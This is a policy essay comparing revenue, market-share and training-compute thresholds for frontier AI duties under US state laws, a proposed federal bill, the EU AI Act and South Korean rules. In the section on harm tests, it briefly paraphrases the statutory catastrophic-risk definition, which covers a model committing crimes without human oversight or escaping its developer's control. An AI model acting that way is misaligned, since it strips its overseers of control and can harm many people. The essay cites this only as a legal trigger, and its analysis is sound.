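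The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June that preceded the bill, did not treat a company as a frontier developer if it had no more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, whatever it had trained. It defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, as the state laws do. In the FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated 22 July, Obernolte removed the revenue floor for the basic duties and added spending to the test for the higher ones.

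The table applies the different tests to four imaginary developers, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue; $3 billion AI spending in 36 months | Basic duties | Exempt | Basic duties |
| Young company with $40 million revenue last year and $60 million in 36 months; $2 billion AI spending | Basic duties | Exempt | Large |
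| Software firm with $800 million revenue last year and $2 billion in 36 months; $600 million AI spending | Large | Large | Basic duties |
| Technology giant with $100 billion revenue last year and $280 billion in 36 months; $60 billion AI spending | Large | Large | Very large |

Of the young company and the software firm, the state laws cover one and exempt the other, and the bill does the reverse. The laboratory with no revenue is the oddest case. It spends three times the minimum for the large tier but stays out of it, because a developer must also have revenue of $50 million over 36 months. That is only about $17 million a year, but a laboratory that sells nothing will never reach it.

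The laws also measure size over different periods. The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 stays below their threshold until 1 January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would add up AI spending over the previous 36 months at the start of every month. A company with enough revenue that spent $40 million a month on AI would reach $1 billion after 25 months, and the large-tier duties would begin 90 days after that (or later if the Act were new).

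The basic duties resemble the states' but are stronger in two ways. A theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident whether or not it injures anyone. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, would apply to every frontier developer. Large frontier developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months.

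The bill would also displace much of what the state laws require. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, who worked with Obernolte on the June draft, says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets. If Congress passed the bill, the software firm in the table could lose most of its duties as a large developer, while the young company would gain some.

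### Lighter paperwork in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, regardless of the developer's revenue or number of staff. All four developers in the table above would have these duties if they put their models on the EU market. So would a company of thirty people with a model trained using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though it would have no duties under the American texts.

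Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from only the first two duties, and only if the model doesn't carry systemic risk.

The AI Act already had special relief measures for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends several of these to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are larger companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July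 2026.

An independent AI laboratory with 400 staff, €90 million in sales and €3 billion worth of chips would qualify, because a company that meets the turnover limit doesn't also have to meet the balance-sheet limit.

Small mid-caps get simpler templates for technical documentation, more proportionate quality management expectations, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new systems) and lower caps on fines. For most breaches, the Act caps fines at the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for smaller companies the cap is the lower of the two. A smaller company with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

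None of this releases a company from the Act's main requirements. The relief on documentation and quality management is for makers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or medical devices. They must still manage risks, check their data and arrange for human oversight once each of those rules starts to apply. The Act's bans apply to companies of any size. The Omnibus doesn't change the 10^25 threshold or the systemic-risk duties, so the laboratory with €3 billion worth of chips would have to meet all of those duties.

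The EU says the Omnibus is meant to help companies grow, because those that outgrow the small-business definition suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. The main change is to raise the threshold from 250 staff to 750. Companies approaching 750 will still have a reason to stop hiring, as French firms did at 49, though avoiding extra paperwork is probably a weaker incentive than avoiding a works council.

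The EU lightened two duties for all companies, which avoids the need for a threshold. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding. One reason given in the recitals is the burden on smaller enterprises. A company that decides its system isn't high-risk under one of the Act's exceptions must still register it in an EU database, but can provide less information than before. Lewis Silkin notes that the company must document its assessment and that national authorities can ask to see it.

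South Korea sets different thresholds for different duties. A decree under its AI Basic Act sets a minimum of 10^26 FLOP for the duties to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Foreign companies that exceed certain levels of sales or daily users must appoint a local representative, whose role is only to give the government someone to contact. Foreign developers below those levels must still follow the rest of the Act.

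### No market-share test, but a test of harm

None of these laws, nor the federal bill, uses market share to decide who is exempt. The closest provisions are in New York and Illinois, where large frontier developers pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the law. Neither statute specifies whether the state should divide the cost by revenue, by number of models or equally. The $500 million threshold determines which companies have to pay, so the shares affect only how much each one pays.

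The American texts include harm in their definition of catastrophic risk, and the three state laws use the same figures as the FRONTIER Act. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving certain help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

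These figures limit which harms a covered developer must address, but they don't exempt any developer. They leave out harm that adds up across separate incidents. If a model enabled 1,000 frauds of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. Even the largest developer could leave these frauds out of its catastrophic-risk framework. Other laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, would have to deal with harms like these.

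The definition also contains a de minimis rule like those courts use. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". English judges treat any contribution that is more than trivial as material, but the American texts do not define the word. A developer could argue that its model helped an attacker only a little and that other programs contributed the rest. Because the definition covers foreseeable risk, the developer would make that judgement itself, before any harm occurred.

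### Who can move the thresholds

More models will cross a fixed compute threshold as developers train larger ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws give different people the power to decide whether to move the threshold.

| Instrument | Who can change the thresholds | Direction |
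|---|---|---|
| California | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Either |
| New York | The legislature, after yearly reports from the oversight office, starting in 2028 | Either |
| Illinois | The legislature, after yearly reports from the emergency management agency, starting in 2029 | Either |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | Up only |
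| EU | The European Commission, by delegated act | Either |
| South Korea | The government, by amending the decree | Either |

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also recommend definitions that keep "frontier model" limited to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative standard. If the best models in 2029 take 10^28 operations to train, the department might reasonably suggest raising the threshold to 10^27. The law would then no longer cover a model that took 5 × 10^26, even though it was as dangerous as on the day of its release. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding that models behind the frontier may become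 a serious risk.

New York's oversight office can make rules to implement the Act and may add to what developers must report. It can only recommend changes to the 10^26 and $500 million figures, because they are in the statute.

The European Commission has the most flexible powers. It can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold as technology changes by adopting a delegated act, which is a rule made under authority from an existing EU law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds that include its capabilities and number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. The Commission can therefore correct mistakes in either direction one model at a time, but this leaves developers with less certainty.

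Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and decide "whether an increase is warranted". Yet the bill's aim for the thresholds could also justify lowering them, since they should cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out those whose activities don't. The official would also have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

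If an official could only raise the thresholds, companies below them could plan without fearing that a regulation would suddenly cover them, and Congress would keep control over any expansion of the law. But if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved able to help people build weapons, the official could not lower the threshold to cover its developer. The bill's emergency orders would not help either, because they apply only to frontier developers and their models. The bill would also limit the states' ability to impose their own transparency or audit rules, so the developer would probably stay exempt until Congress passed another law.

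## Should market share decide which AI developers are exempt?

The AI laws do not use market share, and there seems to be no published proposal to add it. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm a16z, comes close to proposing it in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, where he says that thresholds should depend on "what your presence is like in the market". But *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) proposes revenue as the measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes aiming frontier AI law at large developers instead of at models or uses. That would test a developer's size, but not necessarily its market share. The case for market share below therefore has no named advocate, though parts of it come from people arguing for something else.

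### The case for exempting small shares

Some AI products are nearly as uniform as DES pills, so a developer's share of sales could approximate its share of the harm. Suppose fifty companies sell tools for screening job applicants, all barely modified copies of the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). A company with 1% of sales will probably cause about 1% of the unfair rejections.

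A market-share threshold would also exempt new companies. A start-up that spent $100 million on training before it had any customers could exceed a cost or compute threshold, but it would have no market share. EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that a California copyright bill, A.B. 412, would force small AI developers out of the market or into partnerships in which they would lose their independence. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that companies that modify other firms' models might ignore the rules if they faced high costs and thought enforcement unlikely.

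Large developers may deserve more duties because of their market power as well as their size. If customers can't easily switch, a dominant developer has less to fear from neglecting safety and can pass more of the cost of compliance on to them.

Percentages have two practical advantages as well. Since shares add up to 100%, at most 100 companies can have 1% of a market and at most 20 can have 5%, so the regulator knows its maximum caseload. A percentage also doesn't go out of date as chips improve. Guido Appenzeller of a16z calls any fixed number of training operations "a time bomb", because a leading AI chip now does about 1,000 times as many operations per second as one did ten years ago. (A compute threshold that moves with the largest model would be another way around this.)

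### Why share works in competition law

Competition law has used market share to exempt companies for decades. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. In *Völk v Vervaecke* (1969), the EU's Court of Justice considered a deal in which a German washing-machine maker gave a Belgian dealer exclusive rights to its territory. The maker had about 0.2% of German production in 1963, according to the case papers on the legal website lagen.nu. The court held that even a strict exclusive deal falls outside the ban if it hardly affects the market because the companies' position is weak.

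The European Commission's *De Minimis Notice* (2014) normally exempts an agreement between competitors if their combined share is at most 10% of every market the agreement affects. If the companies don't compete with each other, such as a manufacturer and a shop, each may have up to 15%. The Commission promises not to open cases against agreements within these thresholds. Exceeding them doesn't make an agreement illegal, since the agreement may still have little effect.

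The exemption does not cover restrictions "by object", meaning agreements that are harmful by nature, such as competitors fixing prices or dividing customers. This exception follows *Expedia Inc. v Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012). The French railway company SNCF and the travel website Expedia had set up a joint online travel agency, and the French competition authority fined them for favouring it over its rivals. France's highest civil court asked whether a national authority could punish an agreement below the Commission's thresholds.

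The Court of Justice said that a national authority could act against an agreement below the market-share thresholds in the Commission's de minimis notice, provided the agreement appreciably restricted competition. The notice limits only the Commission's own discretion, and national authorities may take its thresholds into account but don't have to. The court added that an agreement with an anti-competitive object, if it may affect trade between member states, is always an appreciable restriction, whatever its actual effects. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) criticised the court for deciding this last point unnecessarily, because it had already answered the French court's question.

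Market share suits the remaining agreements because the harm they do depends largely on market power. If a brewery with 1% of beer sales makes its pubs buy only its own beer, rival brewers can still supply nearly every other pub, but if a brewery with 80% does the same, they may have nowhere to sell.

The same reasoning removes the exemption for companies that already dominate a market. Chilling Competition's blog post *De minimis and Article 102 TFEU* (2015) notes that the Court of Justice refused in *Post Danmark II* to set a de minimis threshold for dominant firms. The post argues that when a dominant firm's conduct is likely to exclude rivals, the effect is appreciable by definition.

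The harm to each victim of AI fraud doesn't depend on the developer's market share. Someone tricked out of $5,000 by a cloned voice loses the same amount whether the voice model's developer has 1% of the market or 80%.

### When the market grows

Suppose 50 million people use AI models, and one million of them, or 2%, use one developer's models. Criminals among those one million users commit $20 million of fraud a year with the models. If the market then grows tenfold while the developer's usage and the fraud stay the same, the developer's share falls to 0.2%, and a law that exempts developers with less than 1% of the market now exempts it.

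The exemption also becomes more generous as the problem gets worse. If everyone's models are equally prone to fraud, the total was $1 billion before the growth and is $10 billion after it. The largest harm that an exempt developer could cause is

cutoff × total harm,

which rises from $10 million to $100 million. Nothing in the economics of exemptions justifies this. The $1 million duty in the earlier example was worthwhile above $2.5 million of expected harm, however much harm other firms did. To keep the threshold there, the regulator would have to lower the cutoff from 0.25% to 0.025% as the market grew. It would need a yearly estimate of the total harm to do this, and it would be simpler to set the limit in dollars.

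Conversely, a shrinking market can push a developer over the cutoff even though it has done nothing new. A developer with a 0.8% share would exceed the cutoff if companies with half the market closed and their customers stopped using AI. The European Commission reduces the effect of such changes by letting companies exceed its thresholds by up to two percentage points for two successive calendar years. That helps a company whose share rises briefly, but it wouldn't correct for a lasting change in the size of the market.

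A market-share test can also impose duties on a developer that does almost no harm. A company could have 90% of the market for models that identify birds from recordings, but only 3,000 customers, and its mistakes might cost them $2,000 a year in total. Requiring it to run a $1 million safety programme would be far out of proportion to that harm.

A legislature might try to fix both problems by adding an absolute test. In competition law, a separate notice on trade between EU countries similarly pairs a 5% market share with a turnover of €40 million. The table applies four possible rules to the fraud-prone developer and the bird-recording company.

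| Rule | Fraud-prone developer: 0.2% share, $20 million harm | Bird-recording company: 90% share, $2,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt if share is below 1% | Exempt | Covered |
| Exempt only if share is below 1% and harm is below $2.5 million | Covered | Covered |
| Exempt if either is below its limit | Exempt | Exempt |
| Exempt if harm is below $2.5 million | Covered | Exempt |

Only the last rule gives sensible results for both companies, and it ignores market share. A regulator will rarely know the harm this precisely, but a share test has the same problem because it uses market share as a proxy for that harm.

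### Which market, and whose use?

A company can't calculate its share until someone defines the market. Competition authorities do this by product and geographic area, largely by asking what customers would accept as a substitute. A developer of voice-cloning models might have 30% of the market for synthetic speech and 0.2% of the market for all generative AI. A general-purpose model competes with translators, search engines and programming tools, so its developer could have a different share in each market.

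Even a narrower market can be hard to measure. In the *Expedia* case, the French authority found that the companies had more than 10% of the market for online travel agencies. Expedia replied that the authority had overestimated their agency's share, and the Paris appeal court didn't directly settle the point. *A narrower "safe harbour" for companies with low market shares*, a briefing by the law firm Eubelius, explains that the Commission won't fine companies that believed in good faith that they were below its thresholds. If an AI law had the same protection, regulators would have trouble punishing developers that chose a market definition that put them below the threshold.

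The regulator would then have to decide how to measure market share, such as by the number of users, the value of sales or the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Developer | Share of users | Share of tokens | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 90% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Paid office assistant | 9.5% | 20% | 39.5% |
| Programming agent for companies | 0.5% | 50% | 60% |

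A 1% market-share cutoff would exempt a free chatbot if the law counted sales, and a programming agent with few users if it counted users. The De Minimis Notice normally measures market share by sales value, which makes sense for products such as washing machines but would give almost no weight to a free chatbot that 90% of users rely on. Counting tokens is also flawed, because an agent that checks its work ten times before answering may use far more tokens without doing more harm.

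Use is even harder to count for open-weight models, because other people run copies on their own computers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that developers may not know how people use their models after release, especially open ones, and that regulators may need other ways to monitor the market. Download figures are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a million people through a hosting company while a thousand others are never used.

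Suppose a developer serves 0.5% of the market itself, and 90 hosting companies each serve another 0.1% with copies of its model. If the law counts use toward the market share of whoever runs the model, a 1% cutoff exempts the developer and all the hosts, which together serve 9.5% of the market. If the law counts the hosts' use toward the developer's share, the developer is covered at 9.5%, but it may be unable to monitor the copies or correct their faults.

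A regulator would also have to decide whose market share includes modified copies of a model. Appenzeller and Perault describe a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's open-weight Llama on reasoning examples from one of DeepSeek's own models. A regulator could count the result as DeepSeek's, Meta's or partly each. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that companies modifying a model may unintentionally disable its safety features, so counting every copy as the original developer's could make that developer responsible for dangers that others introduced.

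### Many small developers, or one dangerous model

A market-share cutoff could leave much aggregate harm unregulated because of the one percent problem. Many developers of hiring models could each fall below the cutoff and together serve most of the market.

Competition law has faced this problem with beer supply contracts. In *Delimitis v Henninger Bräu* (1991), a Frankfurt publican argued that his contract to buy beer from one brewery was void. German brewers had similar contracts with many other pubs. According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal research service, the Court of Justice held that such a contract is illegal only if new competitors find it hard to enter the market and the contract contributes significantly to shutting them out.

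The Commission therefore lowers its market-share thresholds to 5% where many similar contracts together restrict competition. But it presumes that a supplier with no more than 5% doesn't contribute significantly to that restriction, so twenty brewers with 4% each could together tie up 80% of a market, and all would normally remain exempt. A limit on the combined share of exempt companies, like the one in the rules on dumping, would work better.

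Developers with equal market shares may also cause unequal harm. Two chatbots are in the same market if customers treat them as substitutes, even if only one refuses to write scam messages. Fraudsters will prefer the other. A developer with 0.5% of ordinary use might then account for 20% of the fraud, and exempting it from safety duties could attract more fraudsters.

Market share is almost useless for judging the risk of a catastrophe. An attacker who needs help with a weapon will look for the model that gives the most help, even if hardly anyone else uses it. A popular model does give more people the chance to misuse it. If one user in 100 million would attempt a serious attack, a model with 200 million users would have two such users and a model with one million would probably have none. But this depends on the number of users, not the developer's share of them, and it assumes that attackers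 choose models as everyone else does.

A new model also has no market share at release, and a model kept for internal use never has any. Either could be dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk or benefit that the policy addresses. By these criteria, market share's worst failing is that it correlates poorly with the risk of catastrophic harm.

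An AI law could copy the *Expedia* exception and deny the exemption to any model that is dangerous by nature, such as one that can help people make biological weapons. The regulator would then have to test what the model can do and use the result to determine which developers had duties.

### Using share to divide a bill

Market share is more useful for dividing a cost that someone has to pay anyway. Suppose an oversight office costs $10 million a year and charges developers by their share of sales. A developer with 2% pays $200,000. If the market grows tenfold and its share falls to 0.2%, it pays $20,000 and the other developers pay the rest. The office still has its $10 million and can still inspect the developer. Regulators would still need to agree on what to count, but a mistake would matter much less because it would only overcharge one company and undercharge another.

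Courts could also use market share to compensate victims who can't identify the model that harmed them. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, lists market-share liability among the tort doctrines that AI has not displaced. But Page (2019), in a survey of the doctrine, reports that not every American court accepts it, and that the courts that accept it disagree about how to apply it. Courts would have to define the market here too.

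Compensation by market share can also give developers too little reason to make their models safer. Suppose AI models cause $1 billion of fraud, and a developer with 2% of the market is responsible for $100 million of it. Under a market-share rule, it pays $20 million. Safeguards costing $5 million would prevent $50 million of that fraud, reducing the total to $950 million. The developer's payment would fall to $19 million, so it would spend $5 million to save $1 million.

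*Beyond Market Share Liability*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, suggests that when some products are more dangerous than others, courts should consider dividing liability using information other than market share, if it allows a reasonable and fair allocation. For AI fraud, courts might use a sample of cases in which investigators had identified the model used. If the sample showed that the developer had caused 10% of the losses, it would pay $100 million without the safeguards and about $50 million with them, so the safeguards would be well worth buying.

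A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability among the companies in the value chain of a model that caused harm. A victim could collect the full damages from any one liable company, even if it had only 0.2% of the market.

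## Does training compute separate low-risk developers from high-risk ones?

Training compute avoids several problems with market share. A developer can calculate its figure before it has any customers, nobody has to define a market, and the figure doesn't shrink when other companies grow. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called it the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. AI has changed considerably since then, and some parts of their argument now apply less well than others.

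### The case for counting operations

Training a model with more compute usually lowers its loss, which means it makes smaller errors when predicting data it hasn't seen. Models with a lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. Better models tend to be more dangerous, because criminals can do more with them and everyone else relies on them for more important work. Heim and Koessler admit that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

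Abilities can also appear suddenly as training compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could hardly add or multiply, but scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. A regulator who had tested only the early versions would not have expected the jump.

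The practical advantages are easier to defend. A common rule of thumb is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A developer planning a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens can expect to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it knows before it starts that it will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

After training, a cloud company could confirm how much computing the developer used without seeing the model or its data, though so far this is only a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders often have to estimate the compute themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, does this for many leading models using their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

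Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out the cost of staff and experiments. Few university departments or young companies can spend $70 million on one training run, so a threshold of 10^26 exempts most of them without a separate test of size.

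Both papers recommend compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would have the threshold trigger duties such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and would choose the required safeguards based on the test results. Although they defend compute thresholds, they think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright. A hiring model that unfairly rejects applicants can add to aggregate harm even if training it took very little compute.

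### How well does compute predict ability?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark, came from training compute, release date, developer and everything else.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. But Mertens and colleagues attributed 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of their period, to compute. Compute is therefore a much better guide to which models lead than to how the rest compare. A fixed threshold starts near the leading models but ends up far below them, where compute is least informative.

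Efficiency varies widely even within one company. After adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with about 2.4 × 10^24 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 10^26, but every threshold now in force for general-purpose models would exempt the efficient model from the heavier duties.

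Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily dodge a compute threshold, because using less compute makes a worse model. This holds for big reductions, but less so for small ones. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. If the developer planning to use 20 trillion tokens used 15 trillion instead, training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold. By the same formula, the model's score would fall only from 50% to about 47.5%.

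These scores measure ability, which is not a direct measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds on this ground in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her paper as arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that risk doesn't always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training.

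Governor Newsom made a related objection in his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Yet he later signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold.

Biology provides the clearest example of a small model that might be dangerous. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model anyway, partly because the AI Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. President Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological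 data. Heim and Koessler weren't sure this made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold would cover many developers, and researchers know less about how ability grows with compute in biology.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. If a threshold only decides which models get a closer look, it can be crude. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, since the regulator can relax the developers' duties once testing shows the models are harmless. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody takes the closer look. The Commission's power to designate individual models partly remedies this, but the three state laws include no such power.

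### More models cross a fixed line

In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but might be above it. The 33 include a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, but none from DeepSeek, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release while using less training compute.

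Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of frontier AI models will rise. They first estimated growth in the total computing power that the world will use for AI. They averaged a projection of 3.4-fold growth a year with the 6.3-fold that historical data suggested, giving the projection three times the weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into running models and experiments.

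Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which was 37% of that year's training compute. All the models at least a tenth of its size, including Gemini Ultra, together used about 90%.

| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
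|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. In the historical data, each tenfold band of model sizes received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, which implies that each band contains roughly the same number of models. If that number is 15 a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's size covers 15 new models a year, and the same threshold covers 30 a year once the largest model is ten times bigger.

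Kumar and Manning warn that these are not counts of regulated models. Some of the models will never be sold in the EU, and others came out before the EU's rules applied. On the other hand, their data cover only models notable in some way and leave out modified versions, which regulators might count separately.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection for the 10^26 threshold. Its central estimate for 2030 is 235 models. The estimate falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if there is enough investment to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count as one model.

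As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall to match, Heim and Koessler's $70 million training run will cost about $32 million after two years and $14 million after four. A threshold that once exempted nearly every small company will then cover some of them.

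However, a rising count doesn't show that a threshold is too low. Each of the 235 models would have used at least as much compute as the models that worried legislators in 2023, and with better methods most would be more capable. The larger number would still give the regulator more work, and more small companies would have to pay for compliance. Heim and Koessler accept this burden as a reason to raise a threshold. They would also raise it if models just above it proved less risky than expected, and they would consider how well society had learned to cope with attacks and failures.

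### The same ability for less compute

Meanwhile, better methods and better data let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0)/g^t.

Suppose that training a model able to help with a serious cyberattack takes 10^26 operations, and that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. A developer would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The model would be as dangerous as before, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover its developer.

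A threefold reduction each year is close to a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses that estimate, but the estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

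Newer measurements are mostly higher. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest MMLU-Pro score, and found that the compute required fell 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025, or six- or sevenfold a year. Methods shared by the whole industry improved more slowly, by a factor of 7.5 over most of the same period. But the most efficient developer matters more than the average one, because a threshold fails as soon as one developer can build a dangerous model below it.

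Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, reviews the other estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, including the later stages of training. Its author, Anson Ho, gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A threshold would last much longer at the low end of that range than at the high end.

| Yearly fall in compute required | Source of the rate | Compute required after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
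|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Close to the 2024 estimate | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets an even faster rate than the one in the last row by weighting some levels of ability more than others. The median across levels was 16-fold a year.

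All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers rarely publish their training compute, models can do well on a benchmark without being as good at real work, and one critic argued that an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues might be up to nine times too high. Some improvements also save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so a rate measured on small models may not apply to large ones. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, a threshold would be off by a factor of ten in just over three years.

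Falling training costs are just as serious, because they remove a barrier to entry. If each year training becomes three times as efficient and chips deliver 49% more compute per dollar, an ability that cost $70 million to train would cost about $3.5 million after two years. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, it would cost about $315,000, which a small start-up or a criminal group could afford. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to lower their thresholds to keep up, and that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

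A fixed threshold is still useful because new abilities usually appear first in very large models. It therefore covers the first developer to reach a dangerous level, even if it misses later developers that need less compute. That gives regulators and other companies some time to study the danger and prepare defences. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, they would have about two years before a tenth of the original amount was enough, or one year if it falls tenfold.

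### Distillation, fine-tuning and thinking for longer

Some of the fall in training compute comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers rather than from raw text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3% of the compute to train. If that ratio carried over to modern models, which it may not, a developer could copy a model trained with 10^26 operations using 3 × 10^24. The usual figure for the copy's training compute excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes it easier to catch up, but doesn't let the copy go beyond what larger models can already do.

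Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks or behaviour. Heim and Koessler reported that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training added so little and because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

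That advice is now out of date. OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have exempted GPT-5 despite its better results, while covering GPT-4.5.

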